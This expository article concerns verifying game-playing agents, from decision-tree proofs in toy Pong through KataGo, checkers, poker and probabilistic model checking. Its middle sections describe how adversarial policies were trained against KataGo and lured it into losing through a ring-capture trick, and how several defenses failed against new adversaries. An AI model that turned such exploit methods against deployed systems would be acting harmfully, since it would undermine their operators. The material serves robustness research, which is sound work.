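Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a region of states in which the tree took a clearly poor action. They added a test at the top of the tree so that the tree takes a safer action in those states. They could do this by hand because the tree is small enough for a person to read. Other researchers have since automated repairs of this kind.

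They also found that they could keep the tree unchanged and instead lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units. In the invented example, a paddle at 24 would then reach 28.5 and catch the ball at 28.2.

Each change required a new run of the solver, because eliminating one counterexample does not rule out others. A new action in one region could also cause a miss from a start that was safe before. Z3 found no counterexamples after either change, so either change alone was enough for a proof. Every check took just under 5 seconds.

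The longer paddle changes the game, not the agent, so the original tree still loses the original game from the starting state that Z3 found. Better equipment may be a sensible remedy for a machine, but only if the machine will actually use it. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, asked why changing the paddle was preferable to changing the policy and whether more counterexamples might exist. The final version of the paper settles both points by including the change to the tree and the new solver runs.

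The proof for the longer paddle shows that, from any permitted start, the original tree either caught the first ball or missed it by less than half a unit. An average score could not show this. The bound follows because the longer paddle catches every ball and reaches only half a unit further on each side, and the paddle's length doesn't affect how the ball falls or how the tree moves the paddle before the ball lands.

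### Rebuilding the experiment

The Safe RL Team later reproduced the toy Pong result independently, and found an error in the printed formula and a missing parameter.

The error is in φₜ, the condition that the game follows its rules. The paper joins the rules for the separate pieces with "or", where the formula needs "and". In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So when the ball is in the middle of the screen, the statement "if the ball is at the left wall, then it bounces" is true whatever happens next. With "or", one true statement satisfies φₜ, so the ball may jump anywhere between steps. Z3 could then produce a supposed counterexample for any policy by placing the ball in the lower half at every later step.

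This mistake would cause false alarms but not false proofs. Since Bastani and colleagues did obtain proofs, they can't have run the formula as printed, so the error is almost certainly only in the text. The Safe RL Team confirmed in experiments that "and" is the right word. One of the NIPS reviewers questioned the "or" in 2018, but the published paper still contains it.

The missing parameter is the paddle's speed. The Safe RL Team first assumed 1 unit per step and found that the ball was often too fast to catch, whatever the agent did. The team calculated that the paddle needs a speed of at least 1.5. In the team's version, however, the ball starts in the center of the screen and the paddle in the center of the bottom edge.

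The starting set in the 2018 paper allows any paddle position, so the paddle must be much faster. Suppose the ball is at the left wall at height 10, falling straight down at 2 units per step, and the paddle's center is at the right wall. The ball lands in five steps. By then the paddle's center must be less than 4 units from the left wall, so it has to travel more than 26 units, or more than 5 units per step. At a speed of 1.5 it would cover only 7.5 units. The paddle would miss the ball whatever it did, so Z3 would find a counterexample for every possible tree.

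The proofs by Bastani and colleagues can therefore be correct only if their paddle moved at more than about 5 units per step or if they checked a narrower starting set than the printed one. A narrower set could still be enough to prove endless play, because every ball the agent catches later turns around at the top of the screen, so it would be enough to check falls that begin there. The paddle would then have about twice as long to reach the ball and would need only about half the speed.

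The Safe RL Team also worked out a practical way to write the formula, with separate rules for the tree and the ball. This works because the tree's action affects only the paddle's next position, and the physics determines everything else. For a tree with 16 leaves and the 12 physical situations counted above, the formula needs 28 rules instead of as many as 192. The full check takes fewer than 300 lines of code, including comments.

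The team's check took about 38 seconds on a 2021 laptop because its tree was considerably larger than the original from 2018. The instructions in the published code, Safe-RL-Team's *Viper*, allow the toy Pong tree up to 61 leaves. At that limit it would have 121 nodes, about four times as many as the original.

The teacher was also harder to train than the team expected. The network reached a perfect average over 50 games only after the team steadily lowered the learning rate during the second half of training.

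### What the proof covers

The solver's answer and the induction together establish the following:

*If the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 units per step and a horizontal speed of at most 2, the repaired tree never misses it, however long play continues.*

The same statement holds for the original tree with the longer paddle. It does not hold for the original tree with the original paddle, and nobody has proved it for the teacher network. It also rests on several assumptions:

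- The ball moves exactly as the model describes. It never speeds up, slows down or picks up spin, and it leaves the paddle at the same angle at which it arrived. If a catch could send the ball off faster than 2 units per step, the next fall would begin from a state that the solver had not checked.
- The tree receives the exact positions and velocities at every step, and the paddle responds at once. The paddle also moves at the speed used in the check, which the paper does not give.
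- The software that runs the tree calculates without rounding errors, as the formula does.
- The formula describes the game correctly, and Z3 has no bug that affects the answer. The printed "or" shows how easily a person can make a mistake in such a formula. A mistake that wrongly excluded some of the ball's possible movements would be more dangerous, because Z3 could then declare an unsafe tree safe.

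Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a known model, because engineers have models of most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. But one NIPS reviewer expected a full model would usually be unavailable outside games, and another asked how hard it would be to write the constraints for other tasks. The Safe RL Team calls it a very strong assumption that the exact physics is available in piecewise linear form.

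The linear form may be the harder condition to meet. CartPole's equations are well known but not linear, so Bastani and colleagues had to approximate them before Z3 could check even ten steps. They suggest that upper and lower linear bounds on the true motion could replace the approximation, and that a suitable invariant could remove the ten-step limit.

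## What a perfect test record shows and what it misses

The decision tree for toy Pong scored perfectly in testing but could still miss the ball. A perfect score is still some evidence that an agent doesn't lose often, because an agent that does is unlikely to get one. A short calculation gives the highest plausible loss rate after a run of games without a loss.

### The bound for a record without losses

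Suppose an agent loses a fraction *p* of its games. If the games are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians reject every value of *p* that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the loss rate. It is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

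| Games without a loss | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

The teacher network for toy Pong did not miss the ball in 50 games. It may never lose, but a network that lost one game in 20 on average would still have a 7.7% chance of getting through 50 games unbeaten. Each test game stopped after 250 steps, so the 5.8% upper bound on its loss rate applies only to losses within 250 steps.

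Establishing a very low loss rate takes a lot of testing. At one game per second, 3 million games take 35 days, and a single loss means the record is no longer perfect. For the CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts, a tester would need about 25 million random starts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The bound never reaches zero, however many games are played, so testing can prove that an agent never loses only if it covers every case, as in the five-column ball game.

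### Tests that resemble actual use

The calculation assumes that the games are independent and come from the same mix of situations the agent will meet in use.

Repeating a game breaks the assumption of independence. Nothing in toy Pong or its decision tree depends on chance, so 50 games from the same starting state are identical. The formula would still give 5.8%, although the tester had examined only one case.

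The assumption about the mix of situations fails when an opponent chooses them. In the height-4 ball game, the agent that stays still for the first move of every fall loses only when the ball and the paddle start at opposite edges, which happens in 8% of random placements. An opponent who chooses the columns can drop one ball at an edge and, if the agent catches it, drop the next at the opposite edge. This rare situation then comes up in every game, so the agent always loses by the second ball, even though its policy hasn't changed.

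Changing the starting states can have the same effect without any opponent. The counterexample for the toy Pong tree starts with the ball near the edge of the screen, so the tree's loss rate depends on how often games start there. A tester who always starts the ball in the center could record thousands of perfect games and learn nothing about starts near the edge.

### Agents compared with perfect solvers

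In some games a tester can judge each move instead of waiting for a loss. This requires a perfect solver, a program that gives the exact value of every position. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used such solvers to check agents in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. These agents learn by playing against themselves. Before each move, an agent searches many continuations, concentrating on those that its neural network rates highly, and the search results then become training targets for the network.

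Kong and colleagues chose two games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

They trained plain AlphaZero agents and a version that received the solver's best moves as extra labels. Neither version could consult the solver during play. They then checked every move the agents made in games against themselves, and also tested the agents on positions reached by random legal moves.

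| Game | Agent | Moves that matched the solver | Flawless games | Correct in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Plain | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Plain | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Plain | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
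| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures look worse than they are because the standard is very strict. The solver scores faster wins and slower defeats higher, and Kong and colleagues accept only moves with the highest score, so a move that keeps a certain win but delays it counts as an error. In one game that they print in full, the plain agent made 39 moves, 8 of which count as errors. Three of these only delayed a win or hastened a defeat. The other five changed the result, for example by turning a won position into a draw.

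A flawless game also requires correct play from both sides, and the Connect Four games lasted 36 moves on average. If errors were independent, an agent that matched the solver on 78.5% of moves would play about one flawless game in 6,000, so the absence of flawless games among the 60 played is unsurprising.

In Chomp, any move that keeps the win counts as correct, however long the win takes, and moves from lost positions are not counted. On a square board, the first player has a simple winning strategy. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answer each move in one with the same move in the other. The plain agent played this way on the 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. No equally simple rule is known for other rectangular boards, and on the 10 × 11 board only one of the 110 opening moves wins.

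The agent with solver labels found that move and played perfectly from there in all 60 games, but it chose wrongly in 6 of the 35 sampled positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play from the normal start never reaches many of these positions, so training on such games leaves the agent weak in them. Agents trained only on recordings of good play have a similar weakness. The 60 games also came from only three training runs, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence.

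On the 9 × 10 board, by contrast, the agent was right in all 34 sampled positions but made at least one mistake in 26 of 60 full games. By the formula above, an error rate of up to 8.4% is plausible after 34 correct answers. In the full games, the agent was wrong on 5.2% of the moves that counted, and an agent with that error rate would have about a 16% chance of getting all 34 sampled positions right.

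Winning a game is also weak evidence that the winner played well. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that were lost for the plain agent according to the solver, the side to move still won because the other side later made a mistake. AlphaZero-style training uses game results to teach the network which positions are good, so some of what the network learns is wrong.

Each run in the study used only 7,000 to 14,000 games of self-play, while the public training run of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has produced more than 106 million. The plain agents' errors therefore do not show that a much larger AlphaZero-style run would fail to master Connect Four.

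### A stronger program with the same kind of gap

KataGo makes mistakes too, despite its far longer training. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested it on Go endgames that split into separate small battles, which makes them simple enough for an exact solver. KataGo played against the solver from positions it could win with correct play. It won 90.8% of the time in one set and every time in an easier set.

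On 22 harder puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo found a winning move 73.6% of the time with a short search. Searching longer usually helped, but in one puzzle KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one. It gave the two moves nearly the same chance of winning.

Husna and Müller also cite Awari, a board game for which researchers built a database of perfect play. Two leading programs that people had assumed were almost perfect chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

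A strong program may lose very few games because of errors like these if its opponents rarely reach the positions where they occur, but an opponent who looks for those positions is much more likely to beat it.

### Opponents trained to beat one program

Superhuman Go programs had impressive records before anyone attacked them systematically. One of them, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. By the formula, a program with that record could still plausibly lose up to 13.9% of its games, and this bound applies only to opponents who play like those professionals.

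In work that first appeared in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy, or adversary. It can only make legal moves, like any other player. Wang and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's training method in three ways:

1. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves.
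2. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the network's coefficients.
3. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and longer searches as the adversary improved.

Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. Against KataGo with no search, the first adversary won 99.9% of its games. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

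Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so it could no longer pass too early. The patched program beat the first adversary in all 1,000 games. If those games had been a fair sample of what KataGo would face, its loss rate would very probably have been below 0.3%. But a new adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched program won all 1,048 games against KataGo with no search.

The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its own chances above 99% for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. More searching helped, but not enough:

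| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 72% of 50 games |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

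The adversary loses to amateur Go players, which helps explain why KataGo's training had not removed the weakness. In self-play, KataGo's opponent has the same strengths and habits as KataGo, so that opponent is unlikely to use a strategy that would fail against almost anyone else.

A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, the expert won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, and people have since beaten ELF OpenGo with the same trick.

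### Defenses against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits lost none of its 50 games against the original adversary. The toy Pong network has the same record and the same 5.8% bound. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games even though KataGo now used 4,096 visits.

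Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was the training on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had continued and extended. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third was replacing KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, because some people suspected that the usual type relies too much on small areas of the board to evaluate a large ring correctly.

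Researchers attacked each defended program with a newly trained adversary. *Beyond the Board*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports one more result for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Its visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
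| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness: an adversary could lead the December 2023 version of KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. That adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, although 64 visits were enough for superhuman play.

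The defenses increased the computing power needed for an attack and usually stopped the particular adversaries used in training. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits.

### The Go attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work has reduced the weakness in at least one kind of network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mixed transformer layers with the usual ones. In 720 games starting from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed, the original ring adversary won 70.4% of its games against an ordinary network and 23.9% against the mixed one. However, the adversary had not trained against the new network, and earlier defenses had also done well until someone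 trained a new adversary.

KataGo began moving its training run to transformer networks in August 2026. The project rates its networks by playing them against one another, and those games are unlikely to include a strategy that only a specialized adversary would try. No attack on the new networks seems to have been published yet, so it is unclear whether they share the weakness. The earlier transformer program did, but it was a much smaller effort.

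People still seem to beat some strong programs this way. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that a person can defeat the best programs by playing in a deliberately confused style, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report on the stream, does not identify which versions Ke meant, so it is weak evidence about the newest networks.

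### What a search for losses adds

Random testing estimates how often an agent loses in a given mix of games. Adversarial testing is a search for any loss, in which each result guides the next attempt, so it can find failures far too rare to appear in a random sample. A single loss conclusively disproves the claim that the agent never loses.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game settings in which an agent fails. This is faster than training an opponent to find them, and it works with any type of agent.

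A search that finds no loss is much harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary's success gives only a lower limit on how badly an agent can be beaten, since a better adversary might do more damage. The formula for clean records does not help either, because an adversary's games sample only its own play and reveal little about strategies it never tried.

The nine-round contest shows that a failed search for weaknesses can mislead. In three rounds, the adversary did badly against the version of KataGo it was trying to beat, which might have suggested that those versions were safe. But the final adversary beat all of them, even when they used long searches. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training. Results against the final version of KataGo were also mixed. One adversary stopped improving when it was winning only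 4% of games at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% at 65,536 visits.

Wang and colleagues think that much more training against adversaries might eventually make KataGo too hard to exploit in practice. That would be valuable, but there could still be games it would lose. For the repaired toy Pong tree, a failed search is a proof, because Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" only after it has excluded every possible run. Training an adversary, by contrast, ends when its win rate stops rising or the computing budget runs out, and neither rules out strategies it has not tried.

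## Proofs when an opponent or chance affects the game

Toy Pong has no opponent and no randomness, so each starting state leads to a single run. In most games, an opponent or a random event affects what happens next, so a proof has to cover every possible reply or outcome. This is feasible in a small board game. In poker and games of chance, even a perfect player sometimes loses, so researchers instead prove a limit on the average loss or the probability of losing.

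### Checking one policy against every opponent

An agent with a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, so only the opponent's choices can change how the game goes. If the agent moves first in tic-tac-toe, the opponent has 8 squares to choose from on its first turn, then 6, 4 and 2, which gives at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 lines of play. If the opponent moves first, there are at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945. The true counts are lower because many games end before the board is full. A program can play out every line, and if the agent loses none of them, this proves that it never loses.

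Solving the game from scratch takes more work than checking a fixed policy, because both players' moves branch. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The difference in work grows with the length of the game. With 10 moves available on each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ lines of play, but only 10¹⁰ once one player's policy is fixed.

Many lines of play pass through the same positions, so a program that remembers what it has already checked can skip the repeats. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, or 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same. Lomont found that an unbeatable player needs a table of only 96 positions with one move for each, 22 for when it moves first and 74 for when it moves second.

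Lomont found these tables with Z3, the solver from the toy Pong proof. Z3 searched for a set of positions in which the player always has a good move, after which every reply by the opponent either ends the game or leads to another position in the set. Such a set is an invariant, like the 85 safe states in the ball game, but it has to account for every possible reply by the opponent.

### Backward induction and solved games

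Backward induction finds a good policy to check by working from the end of the game toward the start. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing 1 or 2 stones takes them all and wins. A player facing 3 has to leave 1 or 2, so they lose to a competent opponent. A player facing 4 or 5 can leave 3 and win. A player facing 6 has to leave 4 or 5, so they lose too. The player to move therefore loses whenever the number of stones is a multiple of three. The calculation that found the doomed states in the ball game works the same way.

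In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied finite two-player games without chance or hidden information. He proved that if neither player has a way to force a win, each of them can at least avoid losing. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, writes the condition for perfect play as an equation. Let v(s) be the value of position s to the player about to move: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss. Let T(s, a) be the position after move a. A policy π is optimal if

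−v(T(s, π(s))) = v(s) for every position s.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the agent. The equation means that the agent's moves never lower the value of its position.

Never losing is a slightly weaker requirement than getting the full value of every position. From a position worth 0 or +1, the agent only has to avoid moves that give the opponent a position worth +1. From a position worth −1, the agent loses if the opponent plays perfectly. The empty tic-tac-toe board is worth 0, so an agent can avoid losing whether it moves first or second. In a game that the first player can always win, nobody can prove that an agent never loses when moving second, so the sensible claim is that it gets the full value of every position.

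Researchers use the word "solved" in three senses:

- A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if they know the result of perfect play from the start, even if they do not know how to achieve it. In Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, the first player can force a win, but on large boards nobody knows how.
- A game is *weakly solved* if they also have a strategy that achieves this result from the start.
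- A game is *strongly solved* if they know the result for every position that can arise. The database of perfect play in Awari is a solution of this kind.

A program that provably never loses from the start of a game needs at least half of a weak solution, namely the strategy for its own side. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports strategies for both sides of checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Perfect play leads to a draw, and if the computation is correct, their program achieves at least a draw against any opponent, with either color.

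The team used one program to calculate the result of every position with at most 10 pieces on the board, 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forward from the start until they had connected the opening to these known results. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one in five million of the total. It could skip the rest because a proof that Black can avoid losing has to cover only one good move for Black in each position, along with every reply by White. The rules also force players to capture when they can, which quickly reduces the number of pieces.

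The guarantee applies to games from the standard starting position. Tournament games begin with three randomly chosen moves, and the proof settled only the openings needed for that guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the program will win after an opponent's mistake.

The checkers computation ran on and off for 18 years and may contain errors. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency and verified some parts independently. They also argue that a wrong result 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the result at the start. This is good support for the claim that checkers is a draw, but weaker support for the claim that the program never loses, because an opponent who discovered such an error could steer the game toward it.

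### Neural networks that passed an exhaustive check

The checkers program relies on search and stored results. In November 2026, Garrido Merchán reported neural networks that play small board games, including tic-tac-toe and four-box Dots and Boxes, perfectly without searching ahead. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote every weight from the rules of the game, a practice known as weight-space programming, so none of the networks learned by playing.

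The method uses the fact that a network's on-off units can represent logical rules. If each of *k* inputs is 0 or 1, the unit

max(0, x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1))

equals 1 when all the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. One such unit can detect that a row contains two of the player's marks and an empty square. The network then adds a large score to the move that completes the row. Blocking the opponent earns a much smaller score and taking the center a smaller one still, so the move with the highest score always follows the order of priority.

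These general rules are not enough in some positions. In Dots and Boxes, players draw edges on a grid and claim any box they complete. Taking a box is usually a good move, but sometimes a player does better by declining one to get a longer chain of boxes later. The language model found these exceptions by solving the game exhaustively with ordinary code. For each one, it added a unit that recognizes that exact position and overrides the usual choice.

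Separately written programs then checked the networks in every position against every legal reply. The table shows four of the six games in which a network passed this test.

| Game | Positions checked | Exceptions written in | What the check proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | Never loses, moving first or second |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 | Gets the full value of every position |
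| Connect Four, 4 columns by 5 rows, three in a row to win | 104,399 | 751 | Gets the full value of every position |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 53,651 | 2,537 | Gets the full value of every position |

The first player can force a win on this small Connect Four board, and the second player can force one on the small Othello board. A claim that an agent never loses would therefore be false for the second player in this Connect Four game and for the first player in this Othello game.

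These networks do not show that training produces unbeatable agents. The AlphaZero-style agents for full-size Connect Four, which did learn by playing, still made mistakes. But the exhaustive check would work equally well on a trained network, because it depends only on which move the network picks in each position.

A table of exceptions requires a solved game, and Connect Four and Othello on standard boards have too many positions for this method. For these games, Garrido Merchán tested networks that had only the general rules. Against opponents that moved at random, the Connect Four network won more than 99% of its games and the Othello network won about 87%. Against a program that looked three or four moves ahead, the networks lost all 1,600 games.

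A network for the chess endgame of king and rook against king failed for a different reason. Its individual moves were often reasonable, but they did not form a plan. It always made legal moves, and when it could checkmate in one move, it did so 84.9% of the time. In complete games against an opponent who always chose the reply that delayed checkmate longest, it delivered checkmate only 0.57% of the time and often gave away its rook.

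### A limit on the average loss in poker

In poker, the cards can make any player lose a hand, so no policy can guarantee never losing. Players also can't see each other's cards, which makes predictable play risky.

In rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can guarantee that a player never loses a round, but one can guarantee as many wins as losses on average. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. A player who instead chooses at random, with equal chances for each option, wins a third of the rounds and loses a third on average, whatever the opponent does. This is an equilibrium strategy, and its average result of zero is the value of the game.

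The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average result against the best counter-strategy falls below the value of the game. For example, if a player in rock-paper-scissors picks rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to always play paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so with one point at stake per round the exploitability is 0.25. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

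Calculating exploitability is a form of exhaustive checking. A program fixes the agent's strategy and finds the opponent's best reply at every point, but it averages over the cards instead of recording a win or a loss. The opponent must also make the same choice in all situations they cannot tell apart. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a program can calculate exact exploitability in small and medium-sized games by going through the whole game tree.

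In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) made this calculation for a game that people play seriously. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game, which means that even the best possible opponent would win only about one big blind per thousand games on average.

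Cepheus learned by playing against itself. At each decision point, the training program keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done. It picks actions in proportion to their regret, and resets any negative total to zero so that it can quickly return to an action that becomes useful. The training went through the entire game 1,579 times, which took 68.5 days on 200 computers. The proof does not depend on this training method, because the best counter-strategy is calculated from the finished strategy alone.

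Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because Cepheus's remaining weakness is too small for a person to detect reliably. They imagine an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 games an hour, or about 61 million games in total. The result of a single game varies by about 5 big blinds, so luck alone can shift the total by tens of thousands of big blinds. By these figures, the opponent would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but Cepheus would still have about a 6% chance of being ahead.

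The guarantee applies to the average result over both seats. The dealer has an advantage worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game, so even a perfect player loses slightly on average when the opponent always deals. The bound still covers every possible opponent, including those with strange strategies like the ones that beat KataGo. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exploitability because an agent can do well against a fixed set of opponents by taking advantage of their particular flaws, even if it has serious flaws of its own.

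Finding the best counter-strategy to a poker program becomes infeasible when players can choose how much to bet. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý, 2016) constructs a good counter-strategy instead, which gives only a lower bound on how much the program can lose on average. A high bound proves that the program is weak, but a low one may only mean that a better counter-strategy was not found.

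*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) points out that the usual definition of exploitability covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Equilibria are also much harder to compute with three or more players.

### Exact probabilities for one policy

Many games have random events but no opponent. A Markov decision process models such a game by giving the probability of each next state for every state and action. A fixed policy turns this model into a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

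*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example in which the policy is random too. In state A, the agent moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. Moving down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The probability of going from A to C is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.06 for B and 0.42 for D.

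From such a chain, a program can calculate the probability of losing. Let pₖ(s) be the chance of losing within *k* steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a losing state, and p₀(s) is 0 for every other state. Otherwise

pₖ(s) = sum over s′ of P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. This is backward induction with an average in place of the opponent's choice. A probabilistic model checker, such as the program Storm, does this kind of calculation for large models and can also handle play without a time limit. The answer has a small numerical error but no sampling error, because the program follows every possible outcome instead of simulating some of them.

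A model checker can also find the lowest probability of losing that any policy could achieve from a given state. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) calls this the danger of the state. In a game without random events, the danger is 1 in a doomed state and 0 in a safe one, but random events can also produce values in between. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of calculation for games with both an opponent and random events, where one side tries to raise the probability and the other tries to lower it.

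Knowing the best possible result makes it easier to judge a policy. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes, and it moves in its chosen direction only about a third of the time. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, calculated that the best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822, so an agent that fails about 18% of the time may be playing perfectly. In a simplified version of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, Gross and Spieker found that a trained policy got across with probability 0.7. They calculated that the best possible policy would succeed with probability 1, so the trained policy could be improved.

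Gross also found that the share of good decisions can be a very poor guide to safety. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. A language model wrote a network that chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because the taxi never reached a state where a poor choice would have caused a violation. When the language model revised the network to correct its poor choices, the new version was right in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0, because the taxi always ran into at least one of the remaining errors. After receiving the model checker's result, the language model produced a network that again met the requirement with probability 1.

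Exact results still apply only to the task the program checked. Gross took six networks that always completed two taxi jobs, without the fuel requirement, and tested them on a version with three jobs. Four always completed the third job and the other two never did. Those two failed only after the second job, when the original task was already over.

### Upper bounds when positions vary continuously

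A model checker like Storm needs a finite list of states. When positions and speeds vary continuously, researchers can group the states into regions and calculate an upper bound on the chance of losing. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) does this for neural networks that choose their actions at random. In the paper's environments, the networks' choices are the only source of chance.

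The method has four steps:

1. A program groups the starting states into regions.
2. For each region and action, it calculates the lowest and highest probability with which the network could pick that action anywhere in the region. If this range is too wide, it splits the region and tries again.
3. It encloses all the states that could follow from each region and action in a new region, and repeats the process for the next step.
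4. It finds the highest chance of reaching a losing state that these ranges allow.

In step 2, the program uses the scores the network gives to the actions before it converts those scores to probabilities. An action is most likely when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. An optimization program can find the highest and lowest scores because a network of on-off units consists of linear pieces.

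The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, which has ranges of probabilities instead of exact values. Suppose the network picks a fatal action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 everywhere in a region, and any other action keeps the agent in the region. The highest possible chance of losing within two steps is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. If the true probability of a fatal action is 0.1 throughout the region, the real chance of losing is only 0.19. The upper bound is still correct, and splitting the region could bring it closer to the real chance.

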